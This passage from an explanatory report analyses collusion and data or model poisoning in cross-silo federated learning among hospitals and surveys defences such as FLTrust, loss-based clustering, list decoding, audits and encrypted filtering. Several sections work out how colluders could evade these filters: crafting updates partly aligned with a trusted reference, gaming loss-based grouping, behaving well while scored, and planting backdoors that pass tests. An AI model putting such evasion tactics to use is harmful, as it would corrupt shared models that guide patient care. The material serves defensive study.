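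The second explanation depends on having many institutions. Suppose every hospital has 1,000 patients and equal weight, 0.1% of all patients are attackers, and all the attackers go to hospital D. In a federation of 50 hospitals, 50 attackers supply 84% of D's records, but D has only 2% of the weight, so false records account for 1.7% of the total weight. In a federation of five, five attackers supply a third of D's records, but D has 20% of the weight, so false records account for 6.7%.

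The test also provides little evidence about a dishonest institution. If D and E mislabelled all their own scans, false records would account for 40% of the weight. Because the test measured general accuracy, it could not rule out narrower attacks. In Fung and colleagues' experiment, two data poisoners among 12 clients made the model misread nearly all the 1s as 7s.

### What a competitor could gain

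Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a motive for sabotage, which is that a company can gain an advantage by making its competitors' services slightly less accurate. In their example, a model that should have reached 85% accuracy reaches only 78% to 82%, and the company using it assumes this is the best possible result. Benjamin and colleagues also list competing members among the likely attackers, along with outsiders who intercept updates and alter them on the way to the server.

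Members of a federation may well be competitors. *Technical Report* (2024), a game-theoretic study of cross-silo learning, notes that companies can use the shared model to serve the same potential users. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) finds that most existing incentive schemes ignore the harm a firm suffers when its contribution improves its competitors' services. Such a firm has a reason to contribute less, though sabotaging the model would be a much bigger step.

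An institution that sabotages the shared model receives the damaged version too, so it benefits only if it can keep a better one for itself.

### A game between competitors

Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, studied when this is possible. In their simplest game, $n$ players each have some records and want to estimate the same unknown average, such as the typical recovery time after an operation. Each player is supposed to send the server the average of its own records. The server averages these figures and returns the result. If $e_i$ is the squared error of player $i$'s final estimate, its reward is

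$$R_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} e_j \;-\; \lambda_i\, e_i$$

A player's reward rises when the other players' estimates get worse and when its own gets better. The positive number $\lambda_i$ is the weight the player gives to its own accuracy.

A player can distort the figure it sends by adding random noise or a fixed bias, then remove the effect of its own distortion from the result it gets back. It can also protect itself against the others by mixing that result with the average of its own records, which it gives a weight $\beta$ between zero and one.

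Suppose each hospital's own average has an expected squared error of $v$. If all five hospitals are honest, the combined average has an error of $v/5$. If hospital E adds noise with variance $a^2$, the error rises to $v/5 + a^2/25$ for A, B, C and D. E knows what noise it added, so it can subtract a fifth of it and still get an error of $v/5$. Because the noise doesn't reduce E's own accuracy, E benefits from adding it however much it cares about that accuracy.

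The other hospitals can respond by relying more on their own records. The best weight for them is

$$\beta = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + 20v}$$

If $a^2$ is $20v$, each gives half the weight to its own average and ends up with an error of $0.6v$, three times the error under honest cooperation but still less than the $v$ of working alone. The weight each gives its own average never quite reaches one, so the others always use E's figure a little, and E can always do more harm by adding more noise. Dorner and colleagues prove that the game therefore has no Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player can improve on by changing its own) in which all the distortions are finite. As the distortions grow without limit, cooperation loses its advantage over working alone.

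The incentive is weaker when the hospitals train a neural network. After the first false update, A, B and C calculate their updates from a damaged model, so E can't recover the honestly trained model by subtraction. E must either accept a worse model or train a private copy with less help from the others. The game also leaves out fines, prosecution and loss of reputation, which are central to the sceptical case.

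### Why a penalty for one cheat may not stop two

Dorner and colleagues propose a payment that makes honesty worthwhile. Each player pays $C$ times the squared distance between its figure and the average of all the figures, and the other players share the money equally. If everyone is honest, the expected payments cancel out. Honesty is then an equilibrium if

$$C > \frac{1}{(n-1)^2-1}$$

For five hospitals, $C$ has to be above 1/15, or about 0.067. This assumes that the players can measure accuracy and money on the same scale.

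The players in this game act separately, but the same calculation works for a pair. Suppose D and E add identical noise and tell each other what it is, so that both can subtract all of it. The table compares this pair with E acting alone.

| | E alone | D and E together |
|---|---|---|
| Added error for each honest hospital | 0.04a² | 0.16a² |
| Increase in each attacker's reward | 0.04a² | 0.12a² |
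| Net payment by each attacker | 0.6Ca² | 0.15Ca² |
| C needed to deter the attack | 0.067 | 0.8 |

The penalty has to be 12 times as high to deter the pair. Their identical noise adds up, so it does four times as much damage as E's alone. It also pulls the average towards them, so each appears less unusual and is penalised less. The same masking defeats outlier tests.

If the players can't pay one another, the server can return a less accurate estimate to any player whose figure looks suspicious. Dorner and colleagues later found an error in their proof for this method while using a language model to translate their results into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The method works only if every player gives at least some weight to the server's estimate. A player that ignores the estimate loses nothing by sending unlimited noise. In the hospital example, the threat of a worse model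 would deter a member that wants to use the model, but not one that joined only to do harm.

Dorner and colleagues also extend the payments to training over many rounds. A high enough penalty keeps the noise below any chosen level, but the proof requires a bowl-shaped loss. It also covers only random noise, not the consistent push in one direction that many of the most effective poisoning attacks use.

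They tested the payments on neural networks that classified handwriting and the sentiment of tweets, with three clients in each round. When the penalty was high enough, the third of clients that could add noise did best by adding almost none. In the handwriting test, one noise level raised the model's loss by 0.042. Even at four times a penalty that already made adding that much noise unprofitable, 90% of clients paid less than 0.006 on average when everyone was honest. But a hospital with very different patients, such as the children's hospital, would have to pay round after round because its data are unusual.

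### What people in the field say

The 21 people Kuo and colleagues interviewed mostly described federations whose members already trusted one another. Legal contracts gave these members enough confidence to go ahead. One platform developer reassured clients with accreditation, governance and a clear account of where their data would stay, and said its current collaborations didn't need privacy-enhancing cryptography.

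Some of these arrangements would make it harder for members to conspire. One interviewee in finance said that external clients wanted to talk only to the coordinator, not to each other. In larger federations, however, an "inner circle" of experienced members makes most of the decisions, and two of its members would have more opportunity to collude than two members that have never spoken.

Interviewees also raised concerns about competition. Intellectual property was a major concern, and clients worried that members with the least or poorest data would gain the most from the shared model. Federations therefore tend to form between organisations of similar size. One researcher suggested that two small competitors might form a federation to compete with a larger one. They would have a similar motive to collude if that rival were also a member. Other interviewees expected fewer conflicts when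 members hold different kinds of data or work towards a social goal rather than a commercial one. Hospitals in distant regions may therefore have much less reason to sabotage a model than companies that sell to the same customers.

The interviews give mixed evidence about security. One platform developer could not get administrator access at some hospitals, even to install the agreed system, and such caution would also hinder an intruder. But another said that many companies still keep their data in Excel sheets, and a third said that the researchers and engineers who develop a federation's system often lack the skills to run its infrastructure. These remarks suggest that some systems are maintained more professionally than others, though they don't measure how easily someone could break in.

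Only four of the 21 interviewees worked for client organisations, while ten worked for platforms. There is also a selection effect, because institutions that distrust each other may never form a federation. The trust the interviewees described may not last as federations grow. One of the four client interviewees, who worked in finance, expected that people would eventually not want to rely on a single trusted party. Cryptography might allow strangers to train a model together, although Kuo and colleagues say its cost and complexity still limit its use.

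### One intrusion, several clients

Sceptics treat each institution as a separate obstacle to an attacker. Their argument is strong when the attacker must control thousands of phones, weaker when two hospitals are enough, and weaker still if one intrusion gives access to both.

The malware that Mouri and colleagues imagine for XFED would work this way, although they call collusion unrealistic. An attacker could spread it by exploiting a flaw in a widely used program or tampering with a software update. Mouri and colleagues call the attack "non-collusive" because the infected clients exchange no information, but one attacker still chooses the goal and method for all of them.

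Their detailed scenario involves Android phones. They cite as precedents Triada and Joker, malicious programs for phones, and Stuxnet, which targeted industrial control systems. These show that malware can spread to many devices and act there unnoticed, though none of them attacked federated learning. Hospitals can also share suppliers, such as the makers of their scanners or record systems, or a contractor that manages their computers. They may all run the same federated learning software, since the platform company often installs it for every member.

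A shared supplier can greatly increase the chance that two hospitals are compromised together. Suppose that each of the five hospitals has a 1% chance of an intrusion that could alter its updates. If the intrusions are independent, the chance that at least two hospitals are affected is about 0.1%. Suppose instead that D and E use the same supplier, and that half of their risk comes from an attack on that supplier. Each hospital's own risk is still 1%, but the chance that at least two are affected rises to almost 0.6%. These percentages are invented, but other small risks would give a similar pattern. Whether a 0.6% chance is acceptable depends on how severe the harm would be, which is greater for a model that guides cancer treatment than for one that schedules appointments.

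The risk also depends on what the supplier controls. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that an attacker who reaches a tenth or more of all clients, for instance as an insider at the company that makes the app, can probably control the server as well. The same may be true of an attacker inside a company that runs a whole federation's software. No aggregation rule would help then, because the attacker could change the model directly. An attacker who compromises a supplier that serves only D and E controls two clients but not the server, which is the situation robust aggregation is meant for. If that supplier makes scanner software, the attacker could poison the data by altering images before training, without tampering with the updates directly.

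Common ownership has a similar effect. If D and E belong to the same hospital group, they may share an IT department, and one intruder or dishonest administrator could reach both. The group's management could also order both to send false updates. The federation would have five clients but only four independent parties, one of which would control 40% of the weight.

### The lack of known cases

There appears to be no well-documented public case of poisoning in a working cross-silo federation, by colluders or by a single member. *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, by Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues, presents examples from healthcare, finance and other fields. But its abstract names no affected institution and says the examples draw on documented incidents, academic research or industry reports, so some may not be real attacks. *How to attack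 distributed machine learning via online training*, a post by the security company WithSecure, says there had been almost no high-profile stories about major data-poisoning incidents. The post is weak evidence about federations today because it is undated and concerns machine learning in general.

The lack of reports would be stronger evidence if attacks were easy to notice. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged, and people can notice a small loss of accuracy only if they know how accurate the model should have been. Kuo and colleagues found that clients wanted to compare their shared model with one trained on pooled data, but the law often prevents them from training one. They also point out that it is hard in practice to tell whether differences between clients' data caused a model's poor performance. A federation with a disappointing model could therefore blame such differences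 and never suspect an attack. If it did discover an attack, its members might prefer to settle the matter privately under their contract.

The number of federations in which an attack could have happened is also small. Suppose that 30 federations each ran for a year without a reported attack. If every attack would have been reported, the attack rate could still be as high as about 10% a year, at the 95% confidence level. If only one attack in five would have been reported, the rate could be nearly 50%. It may be far lower, but the absence of reports from so few federations can't establish that.

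The lack of reported attacks is better evidence against crude attacks than against subtle ones. Five hospitals training a tumour detector together would soon notice if it did no better than guessing, and at least some federations would probably have reported such failures if they were common.

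## Which defences work without relying on an honest majority?

If the supplier that serves hospitals D and E also served C, one intrusion would give an attacker three of the five hospitals. The median and the trimmed mean could not then protect the model, because both follow the majority. The server would need information that the updates don't provide, such as genuine records of its own, the hospitals' test results, their behaviour in earlier rounds, or proof of how they computed each update. A federation that uses such information still has to trust someone, but not always a majority of its members.

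### A trusted data set at the server

In FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues proposed in 2020, the server holds a small set of records that it knows to be clean. In each round it trains the current model on them, as a client would, and uses the resulting update $\Delta_0$ as a reference. Each client gets a trust score that depends on how closely its update points in the same direction. Chen, Qu and Xu (2024), in *AegisFL*, describe a later rule based on FLTrust, which amounts to

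$$s_i = \max\bigl(0,\ \cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_0)\bigr), \qquad F = \frac{\sum_i s_i\,\hat\Delta_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the trust score, $F$ is the combined update, and $\hat\Delta_i$ is client $i$'s update rescaled to a standard length. The rescaling means colluders gain nothing by magnifying their updates. An update that points away from the reference gets a score of zero. If four of the five hospitals reversed their honest updates, the server would ignore all four and use only the fifth.

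Colluders do better if their updates partly agree with the reference. Suppose each honest update has a similarity of 0.6 to the reference. D and E can aim for the same similarity and put the rest of their updates, 0.8 of the standard length, into a harmful direction. All five hospitals then have equal weight, and the model moves 0.6 units in the useful direction and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 units in the harmful one. With four colluders, the harmful movement would be 0.64 units. These figures are upper estimates because the colluders would have to estimate the reference, for example from the shared model's recent movement.

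The method also depends on suitable records. In *Secure Model Aggregation Against Poisoning Attacks for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Mao, Ye and colleagues (2024) gave FLTrust 200 clean images from the same source as the clients' data. They report that its robustness tended to fall when the reference images came from an unrelated collection. In the hospital example, a reference set with few children would give the children's hospital a low score even though it was honest.

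Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) object in *MUDGUARD* that holding a data set at the server conflicts with federated learning's purpose of keeping data private. The objection is weaker if the coordinator is a hospital that uses its own patients' records, as Fred Hutch could in the Cancer AI Alliance. The other members would then have to trust that hospital, but they already rely on it to combine the updates.

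### One honest server and one honest client

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) also uses trusted records, but tests the clients' models instead of comparing update directions. The server measures each model's loss on its records, splits the models into low-loss and high-loss groups, and averages the low-loss group. It doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious. The method is meant to work even if only the server and one client are honest.

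The theoretical argument is simplest when the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss on the trusted records. Let $\delta$ be the largest possible gap between a model's loss on those records and its true loss. The chosen model does at least as well on the trusted records as every honest client's model, so its true loss is at most the honest models' average true loss plus $2\delta$, however many clients are malicious. However, the server would then learn from only one client per round, as with Krum. The experiments instead average all the models in the low-loss group, which this argument does not cover.

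In those experiments, ten clients had similar data, and five of them began attacking in round 15 of 50. The table gives the average accuracy after the attack began.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 photographs, false labels | MNIST digits, false labels | MNIST digits, reversed updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 31.8% | 36.7% | 9.8% |
| Median | 33.2% | 41.3% | 10.0% |
| Krum | 60.2% | 48.7% | 97.5% |
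| Multi-Krum | 65.1% | 49.8% | 98.3% |
| Low-loss group | 64.9% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

The new method was clearly better than Multi-Krum only when clients trained on falsely labelled images of digits or, in a test not shown here, clothing. The older rules had no guarantee in any of these tests, because half of the clients were malicious. The server also had a lot of trusted data. For example, it held about 5,000 images in the photograph tests, as many as each client had.

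Kritharakis and colleagues assume that attackers act independently, but two colluders could exploit how the server groups models by loss. It starts one group at the lowest loss and the other at the highest. If honest participants A, B and C have losses between 0.40 and 0.45, colluder D can send a ruined model with a loss of 1,000 while colluder E sends a bad one with a loss of 5. D ends up alone in the high-loss group, and the server averages E's model with the three honest ones. E could even scale up its update to replace the shared model, as long as D's loss stayed more than about twice E's. Capping the losses before grouping would block this particular attack.

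The server always forms two groups, so it may discard honest clients even when nobody attacks. This hardly affected accuracy when clients had similar data: it was 67.0% on the photographs, compared with 67.3% for plain averaging. Kritharakis and colleagues left tests on clients with differing data for future work. If the trusted records came mostly from adults, an honest children's hospital could have the highest loss in every round.

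Even a perfect filter can't replace the data that dishonest members withhold. If only A and B are honest, the server can at best train on their records and its own trusted set.

### Keeping several candidate models

A server without trusted records can put off deciding which model is sound. In list-decodable learning, it keeps several candidates and guarantees only that at least one is good. Liu, Shan and colleagues, in *LiD-FL* (2025), apply this idea to federated learning. The server keeps $q$ models, and each round has four steps:

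1. The server picks one model and one client at random, and the client trains that model.
2. The server adds the result to the list, which now has $q+1$ models.
3. Every client tests all the models on its own validation records and votes for the one with the lowest loss.
4. The server deletes the model with the fewest votes.

If at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the clients are honest, the list must hold at least $1/\gamma$ models, rounded down. With three colluders among five hospitals, $\gamma$ is 0.4 and two models are enough. The two honest hospitals both vote for the best of the three candidates. The colluders have three votes to split between the other two, so one gets at most one vote and the server deletes it. With four colluders, the list would need five models.

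Honest hospitals don't always agree, though, and in a small federation one wrong vote can change the result. Suppose that D and E collude, the list holds one model, and each honest hospital recognises the better of the two candidates 90% of the time. The three honest hospitals outvote D and E only if all three vote correctly, which happens in 73% of rounds. With 40 colluders among 100 clients, the honest clients would win about 93% of rounds. Keeping two models on the list instead of one raises the figure for five hospitals to 97%, because only two of the three honest hospitals then have to vote correctly.

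Liu and colleagues tested the method with 35 clients, of which 40%, 60% or 80% were malicious. On handwritten characters with 60% malicious clients, a neural network reached 71% to 73% accuracy under all six attacks when the attackers voted for the worst model. The four other rules, including the median and norm clipping, each fell to 1% or less under at least one attack. When the attackers instead voted at random for any model except the best, the lowest accuracy was 60%. These figures are for the model in the final list with the best average test result across all clients.

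In practice, each hospital would have to choose from the list using its own test records. That suits institutions better than phones, because a hospital has enough data for a reasonable test. But the proof and the experiments assume that clients have similar data. If C treats children, it may prefer a model that A and B consider poor, which would split the honest votes.

Training is also slow because, with two colluders among five clients and a list of two models, the server picks both the best model and an honest client in only 30% of rounds. The published runs on photographs lasted about 2,000 rounds.

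### Evidence from many rounds

The server can also record how each hospital behaves from round to round. Mao and colleagues designed Romoa-AFL to use such a record to resist poisoning while treating unusual clients fairly. They regard these aims as conflicting. Methods that give more weight to rare data can also give more weight to poison, which is rare too, while methods that remove outliers penalise clients with rare data. They define a model as fairer if its performance varies less between honest clients.

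Romoa-AFL groups similar updates for each layer of the network and represents each group by its centre. Twenty colluders with identical updates therefore form one group instead of having 20 separate voices. A group whose centre lies close to the others gets more weight, and no client loses its influence entirely. The server then combines each group's new score $s_t$ with its previous weight:

$$F_t = \beta\,s_t + (1-\beta)\,F_{t-1}$$

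In practice, the record depends almost entirely on the two most recent rounds. The experiments set $\beta$ to 0.9, which gives the current round 90% of the weight, the previous round 9% and all earlier rounds 1%.

The method also relies on an honest majority, since its security theorem requires fewer than half of the participants to be malicious. In a federation of five, it is close to a majority rule. The number of groups starts at half the number of participants, rounded down, and never falls below two, so five hospitals would form two groups from the start. With only two groups, the server can't compare a group with several neighbours, so it weights each group by its number of members instead.

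Mao and colleagues tested Romoa-AFL on images of digits, in federations of 10 to 200 participants. Under the hardest untargeted attack, its accuracy was about 76%, compared with 70% for an earlier version. In most cases it was fairer than two methods designed for fairness. The exception was a federation of ten participants with one attacker, where each participant had a different digit. In that case, the other two methods' accuracy varied less but was about 20% lower on average.

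A good record can also help an attacker. In another test, 40 of 100 participants behaved well while the server was scoring them and sent false updates when it combined the models. The attack succeeded 26% of the time when the attackers knew the schedule but not the honest updates. It succeeded 78% of the time when they knew the honest updates and kept their own models close to them. Mao and colleagues suggest combining models more often or at unpredictable times. Neither measure would expose two hospitals that trained honestly for 40 rounds and attacked in the last ten.

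### Proving that an update came from the agreed code

The server could instead require evidence that each hospital ran the agreed training program, for example by using attested hardware. An attested processor runs the program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot ordinarily read or alter, and signs a statement identifying the program. The server accepts an update only with a valid signature. This requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. A determined attacker at the hospital would also have physical possession of the machine and time to look for flaws, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such processors.

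The other option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. It doesn't depend on special hardware, but proving every step of training a large neural network takes far more computing than the training itself. Proving only a property of the update, such as its length, takes less computing. "EIFFeL: Ensuring Integrity for Federated Learning" describes a system that can check updates against rules such as FLTrust while keeping them hidden from the server. D could still invent an update that passes these checks.

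Requiring proof of the whole training procedure would rule out attacks in which D and E choose their numbers directly, such as each sending −0.65, adding a calculated shift to every parameter, or multiplying an update by 2.5. The program could also count the records itself, so D and E could not simply report 30,000 scans when they had 10,000.

Colluding participants could still copy their scans or change the labels, because verified computation proves that the calculation was done correctly, not that its inputs are true. It therefore limits them to data poisoning, which is usually weaker than model poisoning but still harmful. The two data poisoners in the experiment by Fung and colleagues trained in the normal way and would have passed such a check.

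### Testing every subset

A small federation can run tests that would be impractical in a large one. Five hospitals, A to E, form ten subsets of three. The server can average each subset's updates, apply each average to the current model, and measure how well the ten resulting models perform. If D and E collude, only the subset of A, B and C contains no false update. Of the other nine, six contain one false update and three contain two.

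In the example where D and E each send −0.65, the honest subset moves the parameter by +0.10, the subsets with one colluder move it by about −0.15, and those with both move it by about −0.40. These numbers don't show which movement is right, but the test results should show that nine of the ten models got worse.

The number of subsets rises quickly with the size of the federation. The table gives the number of ways to leave out the colluders when the server knows how many there are.

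| Members | Colluders | Subsets to test |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 9 | 2 | 36 |
| 10 | 4 | 210 |
| 20 | 8 | 125,970 |
| 100 | 40 | about 10²⁸ |

If the number of colluders is unknown, five hospitals can test all 31 non-empty subsets of their updates. This works even if four of them collude, as long as the test results are reliable. It can also reveal attacks that testing each update separately would miss, because two colluders may each send half of a change that does little harm until the server combines the halves.

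If the server holds the test data, it needs trusted, representative records, as FLTrust does. If the hospitals run the tests, D and E can report false scores. The server could take the median of the five reported scores for each model, but that protects the result only if at least three hospitals are honest, so the method would again depend on an honest majority.

Letting the hospitals run the tests also weakens their privacy. Hospital D could subtract the total for A, B and D from the total for A, B and C, then add its own update to get C's. With all ten models, it could recover every hospital's update. An independent tester is safer, as long as it doesn't cooperate with D or E.

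Small differences in accuracy are hard to measure. If two models disagree on 5% of 1,000 test scans, the difference between their measured accuracies has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Colluders who lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point per round would stay well below that, while the damage added up over many rounds. The server could also train a separate model for each subset for ten rounds before comparing them, but that would multiply the hospitals' work.

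A backdoor can pass any of these tests, because ordinary test scans don't contain its trigger. The tests would catch it only if their designers had guessed the trigger. The subsets with D and E may even score better than the honest one, because colluders who also train on their genuine records contribute real knowledge, and including them may give a more varied set of patients than A, B and C alone.

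### Audits and contracts

Much of the research on dishonest majorities concerns attackers who join under many false names, which Liu and colleagues give as a reason to study such majorities. Five hospitals that have signed a contract with one another don't face that problem, because an attacker has to corrupt or break into real institutions, and the other hospitals know whom to investigate.

They can also send an auditor, which a server in a phone network cannot do. The contract could require each hospital to log the model it received, the records and random numbers it used, and the order of the batches. An auditor could then repeat a round of training at hospital D and compare the result with the update D sent. Small numerical differences between machines are normal, but they would not explain an update of −0.65 instead of +0.09.

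The chance of detection depends on how long the attack lasts. If training takes 50 rounds and the auditor repeats five of them, chosen at random afterwards, the chance of including a false update is

- 10% if D attacks in one round
- 69% if D attacks in ten rounds
- 100% if D attacks in every round.

Audits are therefore useful alongside norm clipping, which forces colluders to spread an attack over many rounds and so makes an audit much more likely to find it.

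An audit can go further than verified computation because the auditor can compare training records with their originals, as clinical trial monitors already do when they check reported data against patients' files. This comparison would expose relabelled scans, but some forms of data poisoning leave the labels correct. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), describes such attacks for cases where certification protects the labels. The attacker changes the training examples too slightly for people to notice, but the model learns the wrong association. According to the survey, these attacks are unfeasible when clients' data differ, which would give hospitals some reassurance. An auditor could also check whether the image files match those the scanner originally stored.

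A penalty deters a rational member only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from attacking. If an attack is worth 1 million dollars to hospital D and the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty must exceed 10 million dollars. If the chance is 69%, about 1.45 million is enough. Kuo and colleagues found that contracts already set penalties for violations, so a federation could add logging and audits to those contracts.

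None of this deters an intruder, who hasn't signed a contract. If the intruder can't alter the logs, the federation may still be able to use them to find when the false updates began, and then retrain from a copy of the model saved before that point. A contract could also require members to tell the others about a breach and to disclose which suppliers they share. That would help the server's operator judge whether five hospitals are five independent parties.

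### Filtering updates that the server cannot read

Most of these methods need the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. Running secure aggregation separately on each subset would not solve the problem, because the server could calculate all five updates from the ten totals. A hospital may therefore have to choose between protecting its patients' data from the server and protecting the model from other hospitals.

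AegisFL tries to do both through homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Chen and colleagues noticed that many filters need only three quantities: the length of an update, the mean of its entries, and the inner product of two updates (the sum of the products of matching entries). These are enough to calculate cosine similarity and distance.

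Their system gets an inner product from a single encrypted multiplication. It writes each update as a polynomial in two different ways. For two entries, the first update becomes $a_0 + a_1X$ and the second $b_0 - b_1X$, with the rule that $X^2 = -1$. Then

$$(a_0+a_1X)(b_0-b_1X) = (a_0b_0+a_1b_1) + (a_1b_0-a_0b_1)X$$

The constant term is the inner product. The same method works for blocks of 8,192 entries. In tests on two small models, calculating one inner product took 24 to 34 milliseconds, about 24 times faster than with the usual way of packing numbers.

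Encryption still makes uploads much larger. A client had to upload about 10 megabytes per round for a model with roughly 100,000 parameters, compared with the 0.4 megabytes or so it would upload without encryption. At the same rate, a model with 10 million parameters would need about a gigabyte per round, which is a lot for a phone but manageable for most hospitals.

AegisFL needs an independent centre to issue the keys and two servers that follow the procedure without sharing information with each other, though colluding clients may cooperate with one of them. It also assumes that no more than half of the clients are malicious and that all of them are honest in the first round. It therefore keeps majority-based filtering private but still needs an honest majority.

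It also can't run some of the rules best suited to five hospitals. Chen and colleagues describe computing the median and trimmed mean under this kind of encryption as an open problem. It can't use loss-based filtering or subset testing either, because both test performance, which requires the models in readable form.

MUDGUARD is designed to work even when most clients are dishonest. Each client reduces its update to signs, which show only whether each parameter should go up or down. It then splits each sign into random pieces and sends one piece to each of several servers. No server can work out the sign from its own piece, but together the servers can calculate how similar any two clients are. They group similar clients, average each group separately, and return each average only to that group's members. The servers never have to decide which group is honest. If D and E form a separate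 group, they poison only their own model.

Under the system's default settings, if all pairs of honest hospitals are equally similar, they end up in one group when their similarity is above about 0.29, or agreement on about 65% of the signs. Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.5, but C, the children's hospital, has a similarity of only 0.2 with each of them. The servers would group A and B together and leave C by itself. C would be safe from D and E but would gain nothing from the federation.

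Wang and colleagues tested MUDGUARD with 10 to 500 clients, with 60% malicious as the default setting. With ten clients, accuracy on handwritten digits stayed between 96.1% and 97.8%, compared with 97.8% for honest clients training without an attack, and no backdoor succeeded. The backdoor that was hardest to separate from honest training succeeded 9.3% of the time when 90 of 100 clients were malicious. Some honest and malicious clients were grouped together early in training, which slowed learning. When the clients' data differed most, accuracy was about 70%, but it was nearly as low without an attack.

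Small groups also create a privacy problem. If D and E imitate A well enough to join its group, they can subtract their own contributions from the group's total and find A's update. MUDGUARD adds random noise to the updates to limit what D and E learn.

The two systems make different demands:

| | AegisFL | MUDGUARD |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients allowed | up to half | more than half |
| Servers | two that follow the procedure and don't share information | at least three, with fewer than half malicious |
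| Clients in tests | 30 | 10 to 500 |
| Result | one model for all | one model for each group |
| Reported cost | about 10 MB per client per round for a model with 100,000 parameters | 48 seconds and 5.9 GB per round for a larger image model, compared with 24 seconds and 0.76 GB without protection |

MUDGUARD still needs most of its servers to be honest. Outside companies could run them, but that would add parties to the contract and systems to secure. If the five hospitals ran one server each, the system would fail once an attacker controlled three hospitals, as the median does.
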